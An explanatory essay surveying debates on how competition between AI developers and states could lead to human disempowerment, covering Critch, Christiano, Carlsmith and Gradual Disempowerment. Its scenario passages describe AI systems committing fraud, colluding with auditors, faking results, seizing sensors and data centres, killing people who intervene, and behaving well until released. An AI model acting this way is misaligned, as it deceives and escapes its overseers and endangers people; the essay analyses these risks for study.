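A later reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* thought the post also exaggerated competitive pressure. According to the reviewer, Critch assumes that much of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change, but large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. The reviewer expected that Critch could fix most of these problems with more work.

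### Would governments allow it?

Shulman also doubted the story because he expected governments to intervene. They regulate companies and even invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, those advisers would tell each country's leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them along with everyone else. The leaders would then have a selfish reason to act, as they do with nuclear war, and a much stronger one than they have with climate change, where restraint mostly benefits other people.

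Christiano thought that only a handful of states would need to agree, and that they were rich enough to accept a large safety cost and still stay ahead of everyone else. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

Critch asked Shulman how likely he thought a race to the bottom between American and Chinese culture was. Critch himself saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, within this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. Shulman didn't offer a number. He said the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it hard to believe that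 competition among company boards could wreck the world without an extreme failure of alignment in both companies and governments.

Another commenter tried to construct a case without such a failure, based on Critch's flash war. Two governments delegate military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to help them but are bad at strategy. Each system recommends an automatic threat and honestly assures its government that the threat won't lead to disaster. Then something triggers the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman replied that governments were unlikely to irreversibly hand over so much power to such incompetent systems, and that a system powerful enough to be given that role should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might see that a system was better than people at many things and wrongly assume it was better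 at this too. Competition could also make them too impatient to check.

The example is useful because Christiano's own definition of intent alignment allows for it. In his illustration, an assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is aligned but mistaken. An aligned AI could also make a mistake with missiles, with worse consequences. The missile example still differs from the Production Web, where people have years to notice what is happening and a truthful adviser could tell them.

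### Letting the machines negotiate

Kosoy reconstructed Critch's argument as follows. Making an AI system more aligned makes it somewhat less capable. Under competition, uncooperative systems must either become less aligned or go out of business, while systems designed to cooperate can make agreements that keep them all aligned. Researchers should therefore learn how to build cooperative systems.

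She saw some merit in this, but thought people with aligned AI could ask it to do that research. The systems might even make themselves cooperative, since this would be worthwhile as long as they saw even a small chance that others were doing the same. Solving single-single alignment might then be enough to solve cooperation too.

Under the prisoner's dilemma scores, Kosoy's small chance is enough only when the systems are very good at recognising one another. Suppose a cooperative system is careful with other cooperative systems and goes fast against the rest. If it can always tell them apart, it gets 3 with cooperative systems and 2 with uncooperative ones, so it never does worse than an uncooperative system and sometimes does better. Now suppose uncooperative systems can fool it one time in ten. Each time, it gets only 1 and the deceiver gets 4, so becoming cooperative raises a system's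 average score only if more than about 11 per cent of the other systems are cooperative.

Critch said that aligning a system doesn't automatically make it good at bargaining, and Christiano agreed. The commenter who defended the flash war added that leaders might be able to judge how well their systems negotiate only if researchers had already studied the problem, for example by building realistic simulations. Shulman shared Kosoy's view that smart, aligned systems could do the technical work on cooperation, but he thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between people who were still developing AI, when aligned systems might not yet exist to help.

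Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's story in a newsletter, thought it required failures of both coordination and intent alignment. He thought the story would no longer be very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe. Critch agreed, which narrowed his claim considerably, because he was no longer defending a catastrophe caused by competition alone despite excellent alignment.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about where researchers should spend their time. Critch expected companies to work hard on making AI do what they want because they profit from it, so he thought an extra researcher would achieve more by working on cooperation. Christiano replied that in Critch's own story the companies try to align their systems and fail. Shah guessed that intent alignment was the better choice for technical researchers, but that each person's interest in the problem mattered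 more.

### People who don't mind being replaced

By October 2024 Critch gave much higher probabilities. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) describes the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people, after which humanity dies out. He gives this a 44 per cent probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. That is four-fifths of his total for this process, so the total is 55 per cent. His 10 per cent in 2021 was only a lower limit, so the two figures don't show exactly how much his view changed.

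Critch's explanation had also shifted. In his 2021 scenario, the boards all wished the others would stop. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he expects extinction because a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of people will be "okay with that", an attitude he calls *successionism*. If he is right, extinction would no longer be a bargaining failure, since some of the parties would not dislike it. Perfect single-single alignment wouldn't prevent it either, because an AI system aligned with a successionist would help bring it about.

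The idea was already present in 2021, in the efficient group whose AI was aligned with members who were not much concerned with human survival. The AI researcher Katja Grace had described a milder version. In her example, a man called Bob prefers a universe full of thriving twenty-first-century businesses to a long and glorious human future in which his own business does less well, and his AI gives him what he prefers. It is hard to say whether this is misuse or an accident.

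This version is the hardest for Christiano and Kosoy to answer with alignment alone. But it depends on a forecast about what powerful people will want, and most people presumably want to live. Critch has to explain why the majority and their aligned AI systems wouldn't stop the minority, and competition would have to be a large part of that explanation.

Critch proposes strengthening industries that specifically care for people, above all healthcare. He hopes they will gain enough from AI to help people keep pace with machines, and that they will lobby for policies that keep people alive. He describes this as regulatory capture on behalf of humanity. The proposal uses a commercial motive to counter the pressure he fears, because hospitals, unlike steel companies that sell to robots, need living patients. But a lobby's influence depends partly on its size, and if the rest of the economy grows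 much faster, healthcare could end up like the careful company in the table's last row.

One commenter on Critch's post didn't understand how supporting such industries would work. The commenter also asked why slow replacement would kill people who had already solved the control problem. The commenter thought technology powerful enough for this would probably make attack much easier than defence, so somebody would be likely to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, before the slow process finished. Critch thinks that if everyone is dead by 2035, loss of control is a more likely cause than successionism.

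In another post, Critch argues that technical work on alignment is not inevitably good for humanity, and asks the people who do it to think explicitly about how others will apply their ideas. This claim is more modest than his forecast, and most of the objections to the Production Web don't undermine it. Better alignment gives an owner more control over an AI system, and how much that helps everyone else depends on the owner.

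### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues, including Critch's ARCHES co-author David Krueger, developed a version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that doesn't require anyone to welcome extinction. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A company needs workers and customers. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, but much of their influence comes from being needed.

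AI removes the need for people one job at a time. Competition matters because a company or state that keeps people in jobs that machines do better bears a cost its rivals avoid. As people matter less to the economy, they have less money to influence politics and culture, and a government that can raise revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to them. Weaker political influence then makes it harder for people to protect their income. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent and could end in extinction, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

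Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, responded with essentially the same objection that had been raised in 2021, and cited Kosoy's and Christiano's comments on Critch's post. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could align each system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. People would still own things and could have AI systems look after their interests and warn them if they were losing influence. He was more worried that a few people would use aligned AI to seize power.

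Kulveit thought this objection depended on individuals having more control than they do even today. The head of a large institution mostly does what the institution requires, and giving her a brilliant adviser may not change that. Another participant compared extremely good single-single alignment to everyone becoming smarter and thinking faster. People would get better at building institutions that help them cooperate, and also at subverting those institutions for selfish ends. He thought it more likely than not, but not guaranteed, that the gains in cooperation would outweigh the subversion.

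Greenblatt's objection is strong for people who own a share of the automated economy, but much weaker for the many who own little besides their ability to work. Christiano's aligned company passes its gains to its shareholders. An aligned AI adviser can tell someone with no shares that they are losing influence, but it can't give them any. They would have to rely on taxes and public services, and therefore on a government that still listened to people it no longer needed. Governments in today's oil-rich states can live on oil revenue and need little from their citizens. Some share the money widely, and others mostly keep it.

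## Christiano, 2021: deploying systems that nobody understands

Christiano told Critch that aligned AI systems would not have let the Production Web destroy humanity. In Christiano's own *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), every AI system is misaligned, and people lose control even though they respond sensibly to each problem they notice.

In Christiano's story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is still worse than he expects. He considers this combination unlikely and puts the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of the three, meaning he thinks there is at least an 80% chance that reality would be less extreme on any one of them. Society's competence in the story strengthens his argument because it rules out the reply that people only needed to be more careful. He suspects that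 a real society would be in trouble much earlier, with people yelling at each other and AI systems stealing and committing fraud until nobody could correct them.

The story also simplifies how AI systems behave. Even in new situations, they keep pursuing results that people will judge to be good, as they were rewarded for doing in training. None of them has a hidden goal of its own, unlike the influence-seekers in Christiano's 2019 story. Christiano considers this simplification one of the least realistic parts of the story, and thinks that systems with other goals would usually cause the failure somewhat sooner.

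### From judging designs to judging results

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories and warehouses, design robots, choose investments and help the US military decide what to buy. People can still follow most of this, and many are getting rich. Defence officials are scared because they have no idea what a war would now look like. This would be a good time to slow down and find out, and the easiest time to do it, but rivalry with China already rules that out. The officials' top priority is to keep the boom going as fast in the United States as in China, since being even a few years behind might make the country irrelevant.

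Then the designs become too complicated for engineers to understand. They can't say why one robot is better than another, or how much reliability a factory has lost to cost savings. They can no longer train AI systems to produce designs that look good to them, so they judge by results. They know that Amazon pays its shareholders, that American cities survive in war games and that customers like the products.

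In the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) compares deploying AI systems that nobody understands to selecting an organism. A breeder looks at how well an animal does, not at how it makes decisions. The less people understand a field, or the less time they have to study it, the more they will let an AI system act and see what happens.

But results can mislead. In the story, an AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no real revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt its communications to make everything look fine. People fix these problems fairly easily by penalising an adviser if fraud comes to light later, replacing false accounts with corrected ones, and also watching the city by satellite.

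These repairs make cheating riskier without changing what the systems are trying to achieve. Suppose a system gains 10 points from an undetected fraud and loses 100 from a detected one. Fraud then raises its expected score whenever the chance of detection is below about 9 per cent. A penalty of 1,000 lowers that threshold to about 1 per cent and deters more frauds, but a fraud that is certain to leave no trace still earns 10 points. In the talk, Christiano says that a penalty could teach a system either to behave well or to make sure nobody finds out. Both avoid the penalty, and he doesn't know which one training would produce.

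People in the story keep adding checks. They audit the auditors and install so many cameras that if one fails, a hundred others back it up. Machines soon build the checks too, in an economy where automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives can discuss their own companies only with talking points from AI assistants. Academics study the new machines much as biologists study an organism, with little hope of contributing anything.

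Many people are now frightened, and Christiano compares their situation to being on a train "moving too fast to jump off". They could still close the new factories while experts worked out what was going on. But a country that did this alone would be accepting military irrelevance, and its AI systems can show it good forecasts of what would happen if China carried on. People also keep going because they are getting beautiful new homes and products they like, and nobody can point to any clear harm.

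For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Eventually the explanations become too complicated for people to check. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem they can't demonstrate, while others report that all is well. Anyone who takes a factory apart finds huge numbers of robots and components whose purpose they can't work out. Since a watchdog can always produce something frightening, people stop listening.

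At the end, the AI systems take control of the sensors. They plant security flaws, destroy cameras too quickly for anyone to notice, and seize data centres to replace the training records with permanently good results. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and every measurement is then perfect. When a reader asked how bad this was for people, Christiano thought people would most likely either die as a side effect of the seizure or survive but hold no power, kept happy with a negligible fraction of the machines' resources.

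Another reader thought the story resembled the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis, with AI in place of financial products that even their designers didn't fully understand. The comparison works well for the boom, but bad mortgages eventually produced losses that banks couldn't hide, whereas the investors in Christiano's story would go on seeing healthy balances.

### Why treaties and regulation still fail

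Regulation in the story works well for a long time. At one stage, untraceable drones can steal, kidnap and extort, and every city needs automated defences. Governments respond with surveillance and record-keeping that make attacks traceable, so someone is always accountable for the damage. AI systems learn to avoid causing damage, and cities become safe again. States also sign treaties against some of the worst abuses. People can tell that these work, at least roughly, because nobody is dying.

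However, they can't tell how the treaties work. Machines run the surveillance, keep the records and enforce the rules, and all of them aim to prevent reports of trouble. As long as the reports are accurate, preventing them requires preventing the trouble. Once machines control the reports, a treaty that has collapsed looks the same as one that everyone is obeying. One reader wondered how people would know that nobody was dying, since they already depend so much on the news for that.

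Rivalry also limits which rules a government will adopt. None of the regulation in the story significantly reduces American competitiveness, because officials can tell in advance which proposals would, and they strongly prefer alternatives that get the same result without doing so. Suppose they are comparing two rules for automated factories. One requires more cameras and an AI inspector, and reduces output by 0.1 per cent. The other bans any machine that a human engineer can't explain, and halves economic growth. If both would cut reported accidents to zero, officials who are worried about China will choose the cameras, even though only the ban would keep people able to notice when the reports stopped being true.

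Competition doesn't make these people careless about safety in general. Christiano told a commenter that sensor networks and occasional expensive audits barely slow them down, even compared with "rogue" AI systems whose developers don't bother. Understanding the systems would slow them down much more, because people learn slowly and the economy would have to wait for them.

The treaties also cover particular abuses, not the speed of automation, so each country still has to keep up. A commenter asked why nobody used AI negotiators to arrange an international halt while people still understood enough to want one. Christiano replied that this wasn't infeasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. His story therefore describes what could happen if rivals don't agree to stop, but gives little reason to think they can't.

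### Would it happen without a rival?

The machines seize the sensors because of their training objective. Christiano says each one searches for plans that people will judge good in hindsight, and controlling the sensors guarantees that judgement. He contrasts this with a story in which helpful machines produce a bad outcome through their interactions. If the machines were aligned, the watchdogs would warn people about the sensors, just as he expected an aligned chief executive to warn its board. A rival might still cause a war in that world, but not this ending.

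A world with the same training and no rival is harder to judge. Imagine that a single government rules everyone. Investors still want returns, families still want better homes, and developers still have no better method than rewarding results. Nothing about the seizure of the sensors requires a second country. Christiano makes much the same argument in the talk, where he describes what he considers the most likely route to catastrophe, and rivalry between countries plays almost no part in it. (He calls such outcomes fairly plausible, in the "tens of percent" range.)

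This government could stop when people became frightened. It would lose some prosperity but would not risk defeat. It might well carry on anyway, since the harm would still be invisible and the homes would still be beautiful. A pause would help only if people used it to find a better way of training AI or to catch up with what the machines were doing.

A rival therefore matters mainly because it reduces the time available. Christiano thinks the story would be much less frightening if progress were much slower, mostly because people would have time to solve these problems, and he says competition between the United States and China could make adoption very fast. How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. If researchers needed five more years and would have had them without the race, the race would decide the outcome. If no method exists, a world government would reach the same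 ending later, unless it permanently gave up this kind of AI.

Christiano doesn't choose between these causes. He lists several things that would have prevented the ending, including aligned systems, deals made in advance, more far-sighted institutions and a competent world government, and says that the story doesn't single out any of them.

### Objections from readers

One commenter asked why no AI inspector earns a large reward by exposing the plot to seize the cameras. Christiano answered that if an inspector could explain the plot in terms people understood, people would already have trained some systems to do so. So the plot must be one that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone points out all the catches. It might depend on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on new AI systems designed by AI that people can assess only through predictions of their behavior.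 He acknowledged that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations.

This assumption is demanding because seizing sensors worldwide would take many steps, and an inspector should be able to demonstrate at least some of them to an engineer, such as a security flaw in one type of camera. But this might not save anyone, because people would probably fix the flaw, as they dealt with the Ponzi scheme, and feel reassured that their checks were working.

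A commenter raised a more basic objection, that people would keep understanding the technology. The commenter argued that today's systems are already enormously complex, but somebody knows how each layer works, and reports would still show how well a new design performed for its cost. Christiano called this the key question. He wrote that reports about outcomes are a kind of understanding, but the kind he is scared of, because attempts to reduce near misses may turn them into full-blown catastrophes.

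The same commenter gave a small-scale example of how this could go wrong. An AI system that designs cars might remove a part that no crash test requires, and people would then die in crashes that a more conservative design would have let them survive. This is much more likely than the system hiding a machine gun in the steering wheel, which would add weight and gain it nothing. The commenter thought designers could add the missing test within a week. People in the story also repair things this way, and it works for cars because drivers' deaths are hard to hide.

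Wei Dai asked why safety researchers don't use AI to improve alignment, for example by having AI advisers propose methods and criticise one another's proposals. Christiano said that they do, and that the systems in the story come from methods of this kind or better ones. In the story, he assumes these methods aren't enough, which he considers reasonably likely if alignment is hard. But he expects that in reality people will have more time to work on the problem and will make much more progress.

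Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, provides some evidence of what AI can now contribute to safety research. It describes an experiment in which agents based on the company's Claude model worked on an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance by itself and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of this gap in around a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

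This result is encouraging for Dai's suggestion, although it did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a score to improve. Christiano's characters, however, need help with a problem that nobody knows how to score.

Dai also wondered what would stop AI propaganda from driving people collectively insane before any of this happened. Christiano expected AI filters to protect most people. He argued that if an attacker's system can predict that a message will mislead someone, an equally capable defender can predict it too and warn the reader. He added that people who send messages might have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability. Dai objected that an AI could argue for a moral or philosophical error that neither the reader nor the filter could detect. Christiano said that the problem didn't seem especially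 hard in principle, but that civilisation might not cope with it.

Christiano's answer on war is weaker. A commenter found it odd that the story contains war games but no war, since rapid technological change gives states real or imagined advantages that they may be tempted to use. Christiano replied that he was mostly extending the trend of the previous seventy years, though he accepted that luck might have contributed to it. But governments in his story believe that a few years' delay could make them irrelevant, so a government that sees itself falling behind has a motive to attack while it still can, much like the states in Bostrom's first-strike example.

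The story's assumption of peace makes it less likely, but the ending doesn't depend on that assumption. A war could even give AI systems an opportunity to take control, as in Christiano's 2019 story.

### Who still reads the code?

Software is a good place to look for the early steps of the story, because AI now writes most of the new code at some leading technology companies. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, puts the share at Google at 75 per cent, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. It was 25 per cent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

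The companies report these figures about themselves, and both sell AI that writes code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave Google's figure in a post promoting its cloud services. He also claimed that agents and engineers had completed a complex piece of work six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls such claims about time "pretty impossible to fact-check". The two companies may also count differently. Anthropic counts lines that reach its production code, and its leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more when scripts and experiments are included.

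Engineers can still understand code when AI writes a high share of it. Google says engineers approve what AI generates, and Anthropic's engineers direct and review Claude's work. Many people at Anthropic think Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues' code, including in how easily another engineer can understand it and build on it. Anthropic's engineers can still open a design and judge it, an ability Christiano's characters lose early on. But Google's figure doesn't distinguish between code that engineers studied carefully before approving and code they only glanced at.

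Careful code review is also getting harder to sustain. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who used to spend a tenth of her week reviewing code would need four-fifths of it to review eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck.

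Part of the company's response is an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they go in. When the company tested it on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool makes the code safer, but it is also a machine checking a machine's work, like the audits of auditors in Christiano's story.

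AI also helps to judge the quality of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Users make fewer corrections when the work improves, but also when they stop checking it closely.

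Some of this work is already judged largely by its results. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its previous rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Studying each fix as closely as its author did would have used up much of the time saved, so the evidence that the fixes worked had to come largely from the fall in errors. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

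Still, this is much nearer to Christiano's boom than to his runaway train. People understand an error count and can check it themselves. Engineers can run a program again, read the part that failed or go back to an earlier version. Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act, which is how Schoen and colleagues discovered that OpenAI's models often suspected they were being tested. People can therefore judge more than results, as long as the written reasoning stays legible and reflects what the model is doing.

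Competition's role is less clear. A company that required its engineers to understand every line would have to hire more reviewers or release its products later than its rivals. According to Semafor, Meta was aiming for a share of AI-written code similar to Google's by the middle of 2026, and such a target rewards output whether or not anyone understands it. But none of these figures shows that engineers have become less careful because of a rival. To find out, one would need to know whether they spend less time on each change when a competitor speeds up.

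Anthropic's view of pausing alone is closer to Christiano's story. It writes that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated pause because it would mostly change who leads. It expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Christiano's characters reason similarly about China, but by then they are relying on forecasts from the AI systems they are considering shutting down.

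## Carlsmith, 2021: pressure to deploy as a premise in a probability estimate

Stories like Christiano's make it hard to say how much competition matters, because all the causes in them act together. Carlsmith breaks a similar worry into six claims, gives each a probability and multiplies them. A reader can then change only the probability of the claim about incentives and see how much the result changes.

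### The systems and the six premises

The claims are about AI systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, much as a person does when arranging a trip. The Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't.
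- *Strategic awareness.* Its model of the world is good enough to predict what it would gain from power over people, for example what would happen if someone tried to switch it off. AlphaGo fails here because its model covers only the Go board.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They don't have to be superintelligent, and several simpler systems working together can count as one.

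Carlsmith calls a system misaligned when problems with its objectives make it do things its designers didn't intend. A trading program that steals is misaligned, but one that loses money because of a bad forecast is only mistaken. He focuses on systems that seek power because, unlike other sources of damage, they could resist efforts to stop them. Fallout from a nuclear accident, for example, is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup. One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum post introducing his report, thought "power-seeking" was clearer than Christiano's "influence-seeking".

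All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
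| 4. Some released systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 per cent and would add a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that don't fit the list. He doesn't claim much precision. With low and high guesses for every premise, the total ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

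### Incentives to build

Carlsmith supports premise 2 mainly by arguing that AI systems that can plan would be useful. Much of what people want from AI, such as running a company or a research programme, seems to involve planning with a good grasp of the situation. Developers may also find that a general planner is the most efficient way to automate many tasks at once, or that a system they trained for something else has learned to plan. Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives. If people want tables and the only affordable wood is flammable, he says, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones.

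A monopolist would also like a machine that can run its company, so none of this requires a rival. Competition adds to the incentive because, as in Critch's Production Web, a company that keeps people in charge of some steps is at a disadvantage and comes under pressure to automate those steps too.

Carlsmith leaves a 20 per cent chance that the premise is false because these tasks might not need planning or strategic awareness. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting that a machine will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. The premise now looks more likely to be true, because many large firms use AI agents, which plan and act to some degree.

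The total isn't very sensitive to premise 2, on incentives. With everything else unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is 3.2 per cent if this premise is set at 50 per cent, and 6.1 per cent if it is set at 95. Even 100 per cent would give only 6.4 per cent, so raising premise 2 alone can't produce Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10 per cent. Premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, has a larger effect. Moving it from 15 to 75 per cent raises the total from 1.9 to 9.6 per cent.

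Competition also affects the premises about release and its consequences. Carlsmith supports premise 4 partly by saying that less responsible actors will use APS systems despite the danger, and that others will feel pressure to follow. Under premise 5, people who accept the drawbacks of making their AI safe may be at a disadvantage when they use it to contain somebody else's. As an invented example, suppose that full cooperation among developers would cut premise 4 from 65 to 30 per cent and premise 5 from 40 to 25 per cent. The total would fall from 5.1 to 1.5 per cent, so competition could account for most of the risk even if premise 2, on incentives, stayed at 80 per cent.

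### The decision to release

Carlsmith begins with the optimistic point that people tend not to buy products that fail dangerously. If nobody could make a cleaning robot that was safe around cats, we would expect the robots to sell poorly rather than kill many cats. Failure is also expensive for companies. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders. He therefore has to explain why anyone would release a system that will later seek power.

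Carlsmith's explanation has two parts: what the developer believes about the system and what it stands to gain or lose. A developer may be wrong about the system's safety. But even a developer with accurate beliefs may accept too much risk, because most of the harm falls on other people.

Suppose a company gains 10 points by releasing a system, but in a disaster it would lose 100 points and everyone else would lose 100,000. The company benefits on average from releasing if the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. If it had to count everyone's losses, it would release only below about 0.01 per cent. If a rival will take customers worth 20 points while the company waits, releasing the same system is worth 30 points more than waiting, and the company will accept a risk of up to 30 per cent.

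Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emitters gain and most of the damage falls on others. But he notes that an emitter suffers little from her own emissions, while the people who release a sufficiently dangerous AI system might die because of it. He replies that any one release may add only slightly to the danger, even if many releases add up to a disaster, and that people have often risked death for power, glory or their country.

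The risk also grows with the number of developers. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 5 per cent with one developer and 64 per cent with twenty. Independence is a strong assumption, since developers who use the same methods may all succeed or all fail. But a larger group of developers is also likely to vary more in how cautious they are. Those who spend least on safety may improve their systems fastest, so the least cautious developers could end up with the most powerful AI. Carlsmith allows that the opposite may happen, because responsible developers may also have more money and talent.

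Carlsmith thinks usefulness is one of the main reasons to expect flawed systems to be deployed. As an illustration, he imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimps will design vaccines, write business plans and devise military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about people and would take power if that got them more of what they like. The scientists keep them in a laboratory at first, but then a pandemic starts, or a candidate wants to win a senate race, and those who refuse the chimps' help lose to those who accept it. As more people use the chimps, the chimps get more chances to seize power.

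The chimps are dangerous because they are useful. Developers will rarely release a system that visibly disobeys them, but they will find it very hard to hold back one that performs superbly in every test. Deception makes this worse, because a system trying to get released has a reason to behave well until it is, much like the influence-seekers in Christiano's 2019 story. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence that the system is safe.

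Early failures might frighten people into stopping. Carlsmith expects such *warning shots* but doubts that they will be enough, because a developer may train away the behaviour it has seen without fixing the cause, and because some developers will carry on regardless. He draws a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about the problem by the 1980s, yet emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. But he also notes that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and that people have refrained from cloning humans. Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, but regulation, lawsuits and customers have kept them from abandoning safety to compete. He concludes that a model of a race isn't enough to predict how AI developers will behave, and that one has to look at the particular industry.

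### What reviewers and forecasters thought

Open Philanthropy commissioned twelve reviews of the report. The reviewers' estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002 per cent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Their estimates for the incentives premise were much closer together. Eleven reviewers gave that premise its own probability; the median was 80 per cent, the same as Carlsmith's, and only Thorstad's estimate was below 50 per cent.

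Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to estimate the probabilities of the premises. Carlsmith (2023) reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares their estimates with his own and those of four reviewers: Thorstad, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel.

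| | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

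The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that developers would want to build APS systems and that safe ones would be much harder to build. But they thought it much less likely that released systems would cause damage on the scale of premise 4, and far less likely that people would then fail to regain control.

This didn't change Carlsmith's mind much, though it made him somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate. He found few of the written arguments persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust forecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a record. He had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. These reasons are understandable, but anyone could give them for ignoring almost any panel of forecasters.

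The superforecasters' answers also illustrate a problem with the method. Their six medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, but their overall estimate was 1 per cent. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 per cent, and his overall estimate was 65 per cent. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, which lowers the product, since even six premises at 90 per cent each give only 53 per cent. When estimating a later premise, they may also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier ones have come true. Carlsmith discusses this problem and tried a version with three premises, which also came to about 5 per cent, though he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

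A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* checked the total another way. The commenter thought catastrophe about 50 per cent likely if APS systems arrived by 2035, because there would be little time to work on alignment. If Carlsmith gave even a 10 per cent chance to such an early arrival, those scenarios alone would account for his entire 5 per cent estimate and leave nothing for the following thirty-five years. The check depends on the 50 per cent figure, which is several times higher than the risk of about 8 per cent that Carlsmith's own premises imply once APS systems are possible.

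Several reviewers criticised Carlsmith's account of the release decision. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought it overstated how calmly developers weigh pros and cons and paid too little attention to their biases. Lifland thought the report underestimated the danger from having many actors. By contrast, an anonymous software engineer argued that the comparison with climate change was misleading, because almost anyone can emit carbon but only a few organisations will be able to build APS systems. That objection is fair while building them takes enormous amounts of computing, but AI would resemble climate change more closely if it took much less.

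### How misaligned would the systems be?

Competition may explain why a company releases a flawed system, but the flaw must also be serious enough for humanity to lose its power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown that it would be that serious. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals will all find certain things useful, including power.

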